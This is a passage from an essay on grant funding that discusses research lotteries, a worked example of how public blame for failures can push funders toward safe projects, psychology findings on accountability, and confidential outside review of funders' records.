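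New Zealand's main health research funder has used lotteries since 2013 to award small grants for unusual ideas. Reviewers check that each proposal is sound and could change the field, then a random draw decides the winners. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020), Mengyao Liu and colleagues report that 63 per cent of the applicants they surveyed accepted this for the small grants, but only 40 per cent wanted it for other types. The survey did not measure the quality of the research. But because the draw is random, the funded and unfunded applicants should be similar, so a funder that followed both groups could estimate how much research was lost when it turned applicants down. That estimate would not cover ideas that reviewers rejected before the draw.

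### When scrutiny makes funders more cautious

Moskovitz said he would share less because critics used the information against him, and this is a serious objection to all the mechanisms above. If people see more of a funder's decisions, they will also see more of its failures, and the funder may respond by choosing projects that can't embarrass it.

In the worked example, the grantmaker preferred the safe project by 1.01. If new publicity doubles the blame for every failure, from 0.2 to 0.4 for the safe project and from 0.5 to 1 for the neglected one, the grantmaker expects 0.72 from the safe project and −0.7 from the neglected one, and the gap grows to 1.42. Publishing only a list of grants and their results could therefore make neglect worse. If critics instead accept that nine in ten neglected projects normally fail and stop blaming anyone for those failures, while blame for the safe project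 stays at 0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.56. The remaining gap is due entirely to the small reward for success.

*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed psychology experiments on people who must justify their decisions and found something similar. It concluded that people think more carefully when they expect to explain to a well-informed audience, whose opinions they don't know, how they reached a decision. When they know what the audience wants, they tend to conform to it, and when they have to defend a decision they have already made, they often look for excuses. Most of the experiments involved students and brief tasks, so the results may not carry over fully to someone who allocates $30 million a year.

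The objection is therefore strongest when the funder is a public agency whose appointees have announced what they want, or a donor whose critics judge each failure separately. It is much weaker when the people scrutinizing the funder know the subject and can see the forecasts and rejected proposals as well as the results. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises funding that is "tolerant of failure", and that promise is easier to believe when reviewers can check how many risky projects a fund has backed.

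A foundation that worries about public attacks could show its records to a few reviewers in confidence and let them publish only their overall findings. Some reviewers would need to be people whose work doesn't depend on the foundation's money, since the three advisers who won grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in the same round had good reason not to offend the Fund.
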